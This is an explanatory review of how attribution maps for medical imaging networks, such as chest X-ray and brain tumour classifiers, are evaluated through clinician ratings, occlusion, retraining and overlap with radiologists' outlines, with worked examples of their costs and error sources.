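# Testing explanations of AI models with clinicians, occlusion and retraining: costs and sources of error

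## What is being tested, and the three usual tests

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input contributed to it. A feature might be a pixel of an image, a time step of a heart trace or a word of a text. For images, researchers usually draw these scores, called attributions, as colours over the picture. The result is called an attribution map, saliency map or heat map.

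Much of the interest in heat maps comes from medicine. A neural network that diagnoses from scans gives no reasons for its answer, so developers show a heat map beside it as a safeguard, assuming that a doctor will notice when the highlighted area makes no sense. This only works if the map correctly shows which parts of the scan the network relied on. Researchers check that indirectly by asking experts to judge the map, by hiding the highlighted parts and seeing how the prediction changes, or by removing those parts from the whole dataset and training a new network on what is left.

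The example here is a network that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two similar networks, which score an X-ray for pneumonia and 13 other findings. Such networks often work on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, so a method that scores every pixel returns 50,176 numbers for one prediction. A positive number means the pixel raised the pneumonia score, and a negative number means the pixel lowered it. When these numbers are drawn as a coloured map, the map is reassuring if the colour is concentrated over the cloudy patch of lung that a radiologist would call pneumonia.

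### Attribution methods

Six kinds of method come up again and again in this research:

- The gradient method computes how much the pneumonia score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Mathematically, it is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel.
- Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in small steps from a reference image (usually all black) to the real X-ray and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's real value and its reference value.
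- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the X-ray, computes a map, repeats this some 50 times and averages the maps. This gets rid of much of the speckle in a raw gradient map.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the network's last convolutional layer, where the image has become a coarse grid of perhaps 14 by 14 cells. It marks the cells that raised the score, so its maps are blurry.
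- Shapley-based methods add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each feature with its average effect on the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed the best-known version, SHAP. With thousands of pixels nobody can run through every order, so in practice the methods approximate.
- Attention-based methods apply to transformers, a type of network that computes weights for how strongly each piece of the input feeds into the others. The methods turn those weights into a map.

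These methods can give quite different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a one-input function, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient method gives x no credit, although only x could have raised the output to 1. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient between 0 and 2, where it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying that average, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. A pneumonia network can saturate in the same way. Once its score is near the maximum, small changes to an obvious shadow hardly change the score.

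In their second example, neither method is clearly better. A function returns the smaller of two inputs, which rise from zero to 1 and 3, so the output rises from zero to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one at every step. The Shapley approach splits the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have risen, whichever rises first. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

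The choice of explanation method also matters on real scans. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, found that Grad-CAM and an attention-based method gave more scattered maps than other methods. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that Grad-CAM maps of a COVID-19 detector consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. Gradient maps of the same network highlighted similar areas, but also monitor wires, tubes and annotations on the image. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would probably have had a higher opinion of the network.

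### The missing answer key

A laboratory test or a panel of radiologists can usually establish whether a diagnosis is right, but no comparable check exists for an attribution map. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if researchers knew what was important to the model, they would not need to estimate it.

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the speckle in gradient maps. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is accurate. Or the gradient may fluctuate sharply at very small scales, in which case the speckle means nothing. SmoothGrad is based on the second explanation. Smilkov and colleagues offered some evidence for it, but a cleaner map does not prove that the map is more accurate.

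Suppose that an attribution map for the pneumonia network highlights the patient's shoulder. The network may have wrongly learned to rely on that area, or the attribution method may have made a mistake. Altering the image to find out which introduces a third possible source of error. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated these three causes. They instead proposed axioms that any good method should satisfy, for example that the attributions must add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real input and the reference input. Axioms rule out some methods, but as the example with two inputs shows, they do not leave a single answer that everyone must accept.

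### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused two properties of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in medicine mostly depends on how well it matches what an expert thinks should matter. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

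Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, seems to produce maps that depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, until no learned weights remained. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same and looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. On a chest X-ray, such a map would clearly trace the ribs and the outline of the heart whether or not the network had learned anything about pneumonia.

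The verdict on Guided Backpropagation is less settled than it first looked. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task and the images, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. The test still rests on a sound principle, that a map cannot explain a model it does not depend on.

The opposite case, a map that is faithful but implausible, arises when the network has learned to rely on a medically irrelevant cue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% of those from the other. Ranking images by hospital alone would place a random pneumonia image above a random healthy one about 86% of the time. The hospital is also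 easy to recognise. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify it, and that network's heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Because these maps came from a separate network, they show that the pneumonia network could have used this shortcut, but not that it did.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested attribution maps by swapping parts of the images. As was common at the time, their training data took COVID-19 images from one source and images of healthy or otherwise ill patients from another. Attribution maps of the resulting networks often highlighted the markers that label left and right, which differed in style between the two sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions moved in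 the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The maps were therefore right that the networks used the markers, although a radiologist grading the maps by eye would have rated them poorly.

Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each Grad-CAM map concentrated on the chest and checked whether positive findings with more concentrated maps were more often right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, map concentration scored 0.484 for their convolutional network at the hospital that supplied the training data, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The network's confidence scored higher at all three sites, between 0.607 and 0.685.

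### Expert judgement, occlusion and retraining

Researchers took up the three tests roughly in the order given here, although the dates overlap, and each later test responded to a weakness of the one before. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022), a heart-trace study from Geneva, named the drawbacks of all three.

The early papers mostly relied on human judgement. Smilkov and colleagues checked whether the highlights on 200 random images fell on the object or the background. Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP and its rivals by how well they agreed with human intuition. For medical images the natural judge is a clinician. A network that diagnoses well has presumably found the signs of disease, so a good map should point to them. Chapagai and colleagues included such a test, using 520 findings that radiologists had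 outlined on Stanford X-rays. With their convolutional network, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked the most representative point. But a miss can mean either that Grad-CAM misrepresented the network or that the network relied on something outside the outline. The main weakness of expert judgement is that it measures plausibility, so it assumes that the network uses the features a doctor would use. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation.

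Occlusion tests an explanation without an expert. If a patch of lung drove the pneumonia score, as the map indicates, hiding that patch should lower the score, and hiding an unimportant patch should not. The test needs few resources, only the trained network and some altered copies of the image. The best-known form, the deletion test, hides pixels in order of attribution and tracks the model's confidence. Researchers can also hide everything except the highlighted part to see whether that part is enough on its own. The two versions can give different results. Suppose both lungs show pneumonia and either would be enough for the diagnosis. A map that marks only the left lung does well when everything else is hidden, but badly when only the left lung is hidden. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that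 these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The main weakness of occlusion is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. The hidden pixels have to be replaced with something, and the replacement can itself affect the score. If a researcher covers part of the lung with a flat grey square and the pneumonia score drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the square may have hidden the evidence. But the drop may also be a reaction to the square, since no X-ray in the training data had a sharp-edged grey square in the chest and nothing in training determined how the network should respond to one. The square could also keep the score too high, because pneumonia appears as a pale area in a normally dark lung and a grey square might look similar. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and Wang, Zhang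 and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, still describe the two causes as hard to separate. Some attribution methods, such as Shapley-based ones, have the same problem because they compute their scores from inputs with features missing.

Retraining is meant to make the grey squares familiar to the network. The researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. If the new network does much worse, the missing pixels probably carried information that mattered. Hooker and colleagues introduced the standard version, ROAR (Remove and Retrain). It takes far more computation than occlusion, because each method and each amount of removal needs its own training runs. Its main weakness is that it tests a different network from the one the map explained. If the original network relied on the hospital's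 metal token, a faithful map would lead the researcher to remove the token, and the new network might learn to diagnose from the lungs instead.

### Tests with people and tests without

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three kinds by who takes part and what they do. In the first, real users do real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of an explanation. In the second, people do simplified tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an explanation. Lay people can often do these. The third kind, which includes occlusion and retraining, involves no people and uses a formal measure in place of human judgement. Studies in which radiologists rate heat maps without diagnosing anyone fall somewhere between the first kind and the third, because they use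 real experts but a simplified task.

Researchers choose tests largely by how much money and time they take. Experts have to be paid, and even a simple study with lay people takes time and may need ethical approval. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, notes that researchers in that field rarely run studies with real users on real tasks because such studies take so long. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted tests without people mainly where earlier human studies had validated the measure, and they regarded success on the real task as strong evidence that an explanation works.

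Jacovi and Goldberg disagree where the aim is faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although none of the highlights were related to how the model reached its answer.

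## Neurosurgeons rating heat maps of brain tumours

The most direct way to test a heat map with experts is to show it to them and ask how good it looks. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) did this with six neurosurgeons in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*. The heat maps explained a network that classifies gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower-grade or high-grade, and is right in about 88% of cases. The grade affects treatment and prognosis.

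The network takes four kinds of MRI scan of the same brain as input. Doctors mostly use the T1 scan for anatomy and the T2 scan for diseased tissue. T1C is a T1 scan taken with a contrast agent in the patient's blood, and FLAIR is a variant of T2 that suppresses the signal from fluid. A heat map for this network therefore has four parts, and it should show which scan type mattered as well as which area.

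### The survey

Jin and colleagues picked two patients at random, one whose tumour the network had graded correctly and one it had got wrong. They made heat maps for both with 16 attribution methods. The surgeons saw the network's accuracy, then its prediction and the heat maps, which played as videos moving through the brain slice by slice. They answered the question "how closely the highlighted areas of the heatmap match with your clinical judgment?" on a scale from 0 ("Not close at all") to 10 ("Very close"). The survey took an hour, and two of the surgeons also gave half-hour interviews.

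Sixteen methods and two patients make 32 heat maps, so a surgeon who rated them all had less than two minutes for each.

### Turning the surgeons' comments into a score

The surgeons wanted a heat map to prioritise the right scan type. One estimated spending 90% of the reading time on T1C and about 2% on each of the others. They also wanted the map to highlight the features inside the tumour that distinguish the grades. One map marked the tumour well on FLAIR, but a surgeon gave it only 75 out of 100 because it didn't put T1C first.

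Jin and colleagues built two measures from these comments. The first checks whether the heat map ranks the four scan types in the order of their importance to the network. To find that order, they calculated a Shapley value for each scan type. They blanked out the scan types in every possible combination, by setting them to zero, and measured the network's accuracy each time. The importance of scan type m is then

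φ(m) = Σ [ |c|! × (3 − |c|)! / 4! ] × [ v(c and m) − v(c) ]

where c runs through every combination of the other three scan types, |c| is the number of scan types in c, and v is accuracy. For T1C, this gives a weight of 1/4 to the accuracy gained by adding T1C when everything else is blank, and another 1/4 to the gain from adding it to all three others. The six combinations in between get 1/12 each. The heat map's own order comes from adding up the positive values in each of its four parts.

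The score is the rank correlation between the two orders. It is coarse because four scan types form only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.67. The network's "true" order comes from a kind of occlusion, so distribution shift may distort it.

The second measure, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), combines scan type and location. For each scan type, it takes the share of the heat map's colour that falls inside the outline doctors had drawn around the tumour. It then averages the four shares, weighted by the importance of each scan type. For example, the weights might be 0.1 for T1, 0.5 for T1C, 0 for T2 and 0.4 for FLAIR, and the shares 20%, 80%, 50% and 30%. The MSFI would then be 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

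*A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images* warns that a method can appear to do well by highlighting a very large part of the brain. MSFI avoids this problem because colour outside the tumour lowers the score. However, it doesn't penalise a heat map for missing most of the tumour, so a map that marks only one small corner of the tumour on every scan type gets the maximum score of 1.

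### Results

Average MSFI ranged from 0.04 for Grad-CAM to 0.54 for DeepLIFT, a faster method related to Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM could not meet the surgeons' first request because it produces the same map for all four scan types. It uses a late layer of the network, where the scan types have already merged.

MSFI correlated only moderately with the surgeons' ratings (0.43). The plain share of colour inside the tumour, which ignores the importance of scan types, had the same correlation. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that drew on a study with 30 neurosurgeons, reports correlations of 0.59 for MSFI and 0.57 for the plain share. The surgeons asked for the right scan type to come first, but including this in the score hardly improved its agreement with their ratings.

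The surgeons also disagreed with each other, as radiologists often do about chest scans. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.16 in the first study and 0.528 in the follow-up, both below the usual minimum of 0.667. Fleiss' kappa, which normally gives no credit for close ratings such as 6 and 7, was near zero in both studies.

Jin and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the 16 methods separately. In one test, they removed the features that each heat map ranked highest and checked whether accuracy fell faster than when they removed features at random. In another, they trained a second network on artificial scans in which the tumour's shape on T1C always matched the grade and its shape on FLAIR matched the grade 70% of the time. When the two shapes indicated different grades, the network followed T1C 99% of the time. Because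 the network is known to rely on T1C, a faithful heat map should mark the tumour there, and MSFI can measure faithfulness in this test.

The table compares these tests with the surgeons' ratings for eight of the methods. The ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Surgeons' rating | Removal test (0 = no better than random) | Artificial scans (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
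| Guided Backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images, did best of the 16 methods in the removal test, but the surgeons rated it 0.1. They rated the plain gradient 0.6, although it hardly beat random removal. Jin and colleagues did not report the correlation between the ratings and the removal-test results across methods, but their published averages give a rank correlation of about −0.08, which is practically none.

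A developer who picked a method by the surgeons' ratings would have made a very different choice from one who used either of the two faithfulness tests. This doesn't prove the surgeons wrong about any particular method, because their ratings cover only two patients and the two tests don't agree with each other. In the follow-up, rankings on the artificial scans had no significant correlation with rankings in the removal test.

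### The case for asking clinicians

Clinicians will use the heat maps, and a map they can't interpret is no use to them, however faithful it is. They also know things that a developer may not, such as how much more surgeons rely on T1C scans than on T2. Without the interviews, Jin and colleagues would have had little reason to include scan type in their measure.

Clinicians can also reject maps that score well. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, ran a larger survey in which neurosurgeons across Canada rated SmoothGrad maps. One surgeon was confused because a map highlighted one part of a tumour and left out another area with more dead tissue. This omission doesn't lower the map's MSFI score, which only penalises colour outside the tumour. The same surgeon said, "The color maps were just pretty, but they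 didn't explain anything". A heat map shows which areas of the scan influenced the network's prediction, but a surgeon also wants to know which features in those areas mattered, such as dead tissue or swelling, and why they point to a high grade.

Some comments were positive. Several surgeons said the maps drew their attention to small second tumours they might have missed. They found the maps most useful when the network disagreed with them, because they could go back to the scan and check the highlighted areas. A computed score would probably not have detected either use.

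### What it costs

Few researchers ask clinicians to evaluate explanations of AI models. Jin and colleagues looked at 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. Of these, 8% evaluated the explanations with doctors alone, 5% with both doctors and computed measures, and 35% with computed measures alone.

The six-surgeon study needed approval from a university ethics board, and each participant received 100 Canadian dollars. The researchers recruited through their clinical collaborators and by word of mouth at a local hospital. Five participants were residents, who are doctors still training in the specialty, and one was a fellow. They averaged about three years in neurosurgery, so the label "neurosurgeons" slightly overstates their experience.

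Recruiting more participants for the larger survey was hard. Recruitment lasted from October 2021 to February 2022. The researchers contacted 236 eligible doctors, and 35 took part. None were radiologists, although radiologists routinely read such scans. Six participants dropped out, three of them after only two scans. The survey took 30 to 40 minutes and paid 50 dollars.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart-care professionals about a planned system that warns when a heart-failure patient is about to get worse. The participants judged three explanations of a single prediction for one patient, based on seven clinical values: a SHAP chart, an explanation showing which changes to the values would change the prediction, and a short rule. Haas and colleagues based the interviews on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a standard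 questionnaire about matters such as whether an explanation is understandable and helps the user to act. Most participants preferred the SHAP chart and found the rule too superficial.

Haas and colleagues wanted to test the explanations during real clinical work, but the system wasn't in use yet. They cite a review of 213 cardiac studies, of which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% asked healthcare professionals, often because of the time and money involved. Three comparable studies they describe had 10, 11 and 26 clinicians, so six is low but not extremely low.

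An average of six ratings is imprecise, by a rough calculation that none of these researchers published. In the larger survey, the standard deviation of the ratings for a single heat map was between 2.39 and 3.04 points on the 0–10 scale. If 2.7 is typical, the standard error of an average of six ratings is 2.7/√6, or about 1.1 points. With so few raters, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 standard errors, or 2.8 points, in each direction. If the average rating is 5, the true average could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 7.8. Averaging over two patients narrows the margin to about 2 points at best.

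Comparing two methods is harder still. If surgeons' ratings of different maps are uncorrelated, six surgeons could only establish a difference between two single maps if it was about 4 points or more. The researchers would need about 115 surgeons for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, though around 60 might be enough if surgeons who rate one map highly tend to rate the other highly too (a correlation of 0.5). At the larger survey's response rate, they would have to invite nearly 800 surgeons to get 115 raters.

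### What a high rating can't show

More raters would make the ratings more precise, but the ratings still wouldn't show whether a map is faithful to the network. If the network relied on a scanner artefact, surgeons would give a faithful map a low rating, just as radiologists would mark down a map that highlights the left and right markers on an X-ray. Surgeons could also rate an unfaithful map too highly. A program that ignored the network and just coloured in the tumour on all four scans would probably get high ratings, and it would get a perfect MSFI score on real patients, because all of its colour would be inside the tumour outline.

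One surgeon in the larger survey saw a map that highlighted areas outside the tumour and would not trust the model, but was "very reassured that the system is telling me that". This is a sensible way to use an explanation, but if the attribution method had highlighted the wrong areas, the surgeon would have rejected a good model.

Surgeons also can't tell from a map whether it depends on what the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation failed the 2018 randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, yet it was one of the best-rated methods in the six-surgeon study. It also did best on the artificial scans and was the strongest method overall on the brain tumour task in the follow-up. These results may be compatible with the failed test. The artificial tumours had a round outline in one grade and an irregular outline in the other, so a method that tends to trace edges might do well on them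 whatever the network had learned.

Later work has made the verdict on Guided Backpropagation less certain, but the general warning still applies. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* repeats that maps from untrained networks can look similar to maps from trained ones. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, which describes a 2026 framework by Savage, Sulam and colleagues, puts technical robustness first and warns against persuasive explanations that fail sanity checks. Running a sanity check before a survey seems clearly worthwhile, because it needs only computer time and could save surgeons from rating maps that don't depend on the network.

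Jin and colleagues accept most of this. Their guidelines list five criteria for a clinical explanation: doctors can understand it, it fits the way they reason, it is faithful, its plausibility is informative, and it arrives quickly enough. Clinicians judge the first two, which concern its form. Jin and colleagues follow Jacovi and Goldberg in ruling out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, and they don't accept plausibility as a goal in itself.

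Jin and colleagues use "informative plausibility" to mean that maps should look reasonable when the network is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. A doctor could then treat a strange-looking map as a warning. None of the 16 methods reliably produced such maps. On the brain scans, some had significantly higher MSFI for correct predictions, but the scores for correct and wrong predictions overlapped heavily, and part of the difference arose because high-grade tumours got higher scores. The same problem appeared in the larger survey, where surgeons gave one map for a correct prediction an average rating of 3.13 out of 10 and one for a wrong prediction an average of 6.65. Trials that measure diagnostic accuracy test more directly whether explanations help doctors to catch the network's errors.

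The guidelines paper also repeated the computed tests on knee MRI scans, using networks that detect a torn meniscus. On these scans, none of the methods tested did noticeably better than random in the removal test, and their ranking did not correlate significantly with the ranking on brain scans. A developer would probably have to repeat the evaluation for each new task and, if it includes a survey, find new specialists each time.

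## Radiologists naming and outlining what matters in chest scans

Researchers working with chest scans have asked radiologists to name what a highlighted region contains, or to outline the disease on the scan so that a computer can compare the outline with the heat map. Both give more specific information than a rating from 0 to 10. A surgeon who rates a map 4 may think that it highlights the wrong place, or that it highlights the right place too vaguely, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

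### Naming the highlighted regions

Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists attribution maps from a network that screens CT scans for lung cancer. They made the maps by occlusion, blanking out one cube of 4 × 4 × 4 points at a time and recording how much the network's cancer score changed. A scan of 128 × 128 × 128 points contains 32,768 such cubes, so a single map can take tens of thousands of runs of the network.

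Gandomkar and colleagues recruited the radiologists at a large radiology conference in 2019, in an area where delegates can take part in short experiments. The radiologists had an average of 11.5 years of experience. The study used 10 benign and 10 malignant cases, and the network had misjudged three benign and two malignant ones. For each case, the radiologists saw the slice of the scan where the map was brightest, with the map beside it. They drew rectangles around the areas they considered important and described each area in the words they would use in an ordinary report.

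The radiologists produced 1,009 descriptions. Gandomkar and colleagues grouped rectangles that started close together into 41 regions and checked whether the radiologists agreed on each region's main label, such as "nodule" (a small lump that may be cancer) or "vessel". All the radiologists who marked a region agreed on its main label in only 5 of the 41 regions (12%).

This figure makes the disagreement look greater than it was, because a single dissenter is enough to break unanimity. The average region received about 25 descriptions. If each radiologist independently had a 90% chance of choosing the usual label, all 25 would agree on only about 7% of regions. On average, 72% of the radiologists agreed on a label in benign cases that the network had judged correctly, and 70% did in malignant ones. Agreement was lower in the cases the network got wrong (66% for benign and 50% for malignant),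 but neither difference was statistically significant. The radiologists came closest to full agreement on normal anatomy, mostly blood vessels.

Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that highlighting a region is not enough, and that radiologists may also need a label identifying what it is. They suggest generating these labels from existing radiology reports.

Gandomkar and colleagues also checked whether the radiologists' descriptions would have revealed the network's errors. In the three benign cases that the network had called malignant, most radiologists described the highlighted regions as nodules. The radiologists also used words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than in the other benign cases, although such words were rare in both. So the maps would probably not have helped them overrule the network in these cases. For the two cancers that the network had missed, the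 descriptions did not differ significantly from those of the cancers it had found. The researchers call this result promising, but two cases are too few to show much.

The study's design may explain some of the disagreement. Radiologists normally scroll through the whole stack of slices, and on a single slice a vessel cut crosswise can look just like a small nodule. The radiologists in the study also knew the network's output, which may have influenced their wording.

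### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentages like these overstate inter-rater agreement, because people who choose between a few labels will sometimes agree by accident. The usual correction is a kappa statistic:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two radiologists each label 100 regions, and each calls 80 nodules and 20 vessels. They agree on 80 of the regions. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80.

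Disagreement among experts limits the precision of any score that uses their answers as the standard. If two radiologists' ratings correlate at 0.5, a measure that captured everything they have in common could correlate with either radiologist's ratings at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging the ratings of four such radiologists would raise the limit to about 0.89. However, averaging reduces only random differences. If all four tend to draw generous outlines, their average will be generous too.

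### Measuring overlap with an outline

The standard measure of how well a map matches an outline is intersection over union (IoU). The researcher first turns the map into a region by keeping only the pixels above some threshold, and then calculates

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose a radiologist's outline covers 2,000 pixels, the map's region covers 3,000, and they share 1,500. The combined area is 2,000 + 3,000 − 1,500 = 3,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,500 / 3,500, or 0.43, even though the map's region covers three quarters of the radiologist's outline.

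A region that is too large scores badly even if it is in the right place. If it covers the whole outline but has three times the area, its IoU is 1/3. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this effect for class activation mapping, the method Grad-CAM developed from. The method's boxes were typically 5.92 times as large as the ones radiologists drew, and a box that large can't have an IoU above 0.17.

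The scores also depend on the threshold. Qiu first kept every pixel above 50% of the map's range, and 53% of the resulting boxes reached an IoU of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 70% increased that share to 59% but halved the share that reached an IoU of 0.5, from 14% to 7%. The maps were the same in both cases, so scores from studies with different thresholds are not comparable.

A looser measure, the hit rate, avoids thresholds altogether. It counts how often the map's highest point falls inside the outline.

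### CheXlocalize

A team at Stanford used both measures to build CheXlocalize, a public benchmark for chest X-rays. Its test set contains 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten kinds of finding, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs, and medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Three other radiologists, certified in Vietnam, outlined the same findings under the same instructions. The team scored their outlines against the first two radiologists' to measure how well human experts do on the same test.

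The team tested seven attribution methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. They ran three on three network designs (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4) and the other four on DenseNet121 only. Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 generally did best, so the team compared that combination with the radiologists.

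The maps' IoU was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', and their hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76% lower. To keep the comparison fair, the team scored only X-rays on which the finding was present, so the network's false positives did not lower the maps' scores.

The maps did worst on small findings and on those with complicated shapes. In the team's regressions, IoU rose by about 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding, and fell by about 0.43 from the least to the most elongated. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid was stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels wide, which is too coarse to follow a thin tube. IoU itself also contributes to the effect of size, because a map that is off by one cell loses little overlap on an enlarged heart but may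 miss a small nodule completely.

The Grad-CAM maps had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the maps' IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. Grad-CAM is still unlikely to be better than radiologists at finding consolidation, because its hit rate was no higher than theirs on any of the ten findings.

A more plausible explanation is that the two groups drew outlines of different sizes. Qiu found that the second group's outlines typically had only 68% of the area of the first group's. At that ratio, the IoU can't exceed 0.68, even if the smaller outline lies entirely inside the larger one and both groups have found the same disease. Generous reference outlines also favour large, blurry maps over careful, tight outlines.

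The radiologists' highest average IoU was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. They agreed much more on where a finding was than on where it ended, and for four findings their hit rate was above 0.9. Agreement on normal anatomy can be much higher. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, radiologists drew boxes around the heart and lungs, and the average IoU between different radiologists' boxes was about 0.92. Disease often has no sharp edge, so radiologists have to judge where it ends.

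### What a low overlap can mean

A low score may mean that the attribution method failed, that the network relied on something outside the outline, or that the outline was too loose or too tight. The Stanford team acknowledged that they could not tell whether the network or the attribution method was at fault.

The network scored 0.969 at detecting medical devices, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to mark a thin tube. Or the network may have recognised patients with devices from other signs, such as the position in which very ill patients are X-rayed, in which case the map could be faithful to what the network used.

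Comparing networks can sometimes narrow down the cause. Chapagai and colleagues scored a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which reads an image as a grid of patches, against the same CheXlocalize outlines. The two networks were about equally accurate, but Grad-CAM maps had a hit rate of only 38% for the transformer, compared with 58% for the convolutional network. Since the outlines were the same, they can't explain the difference. For the transformer, measurements of how strongly the maps concentrated on the chest correlated only weakly between Grad-CAM and the other two methods, LIME and SHAP (rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.22), but fairly well between LIME and SHAP (0.51 to 0.62). This suggests that Grad-CAM was the problem, although LIME and SHAP could both be wrong.

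Randomness in training adds more noise. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained the same networks five times, changing only the random starting weights. The overlap between the maps and the experts' regions varied substantially from run to run.

### High overlap without a good explanation

A high score can also be misleading, because many findings appear in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray. Qiu tested how much this matters by moving the box from each map, without resizing it, to a shifted position, a random position or the centre of the image. If the map has located the disease, the original box should score higher than the moved ones.

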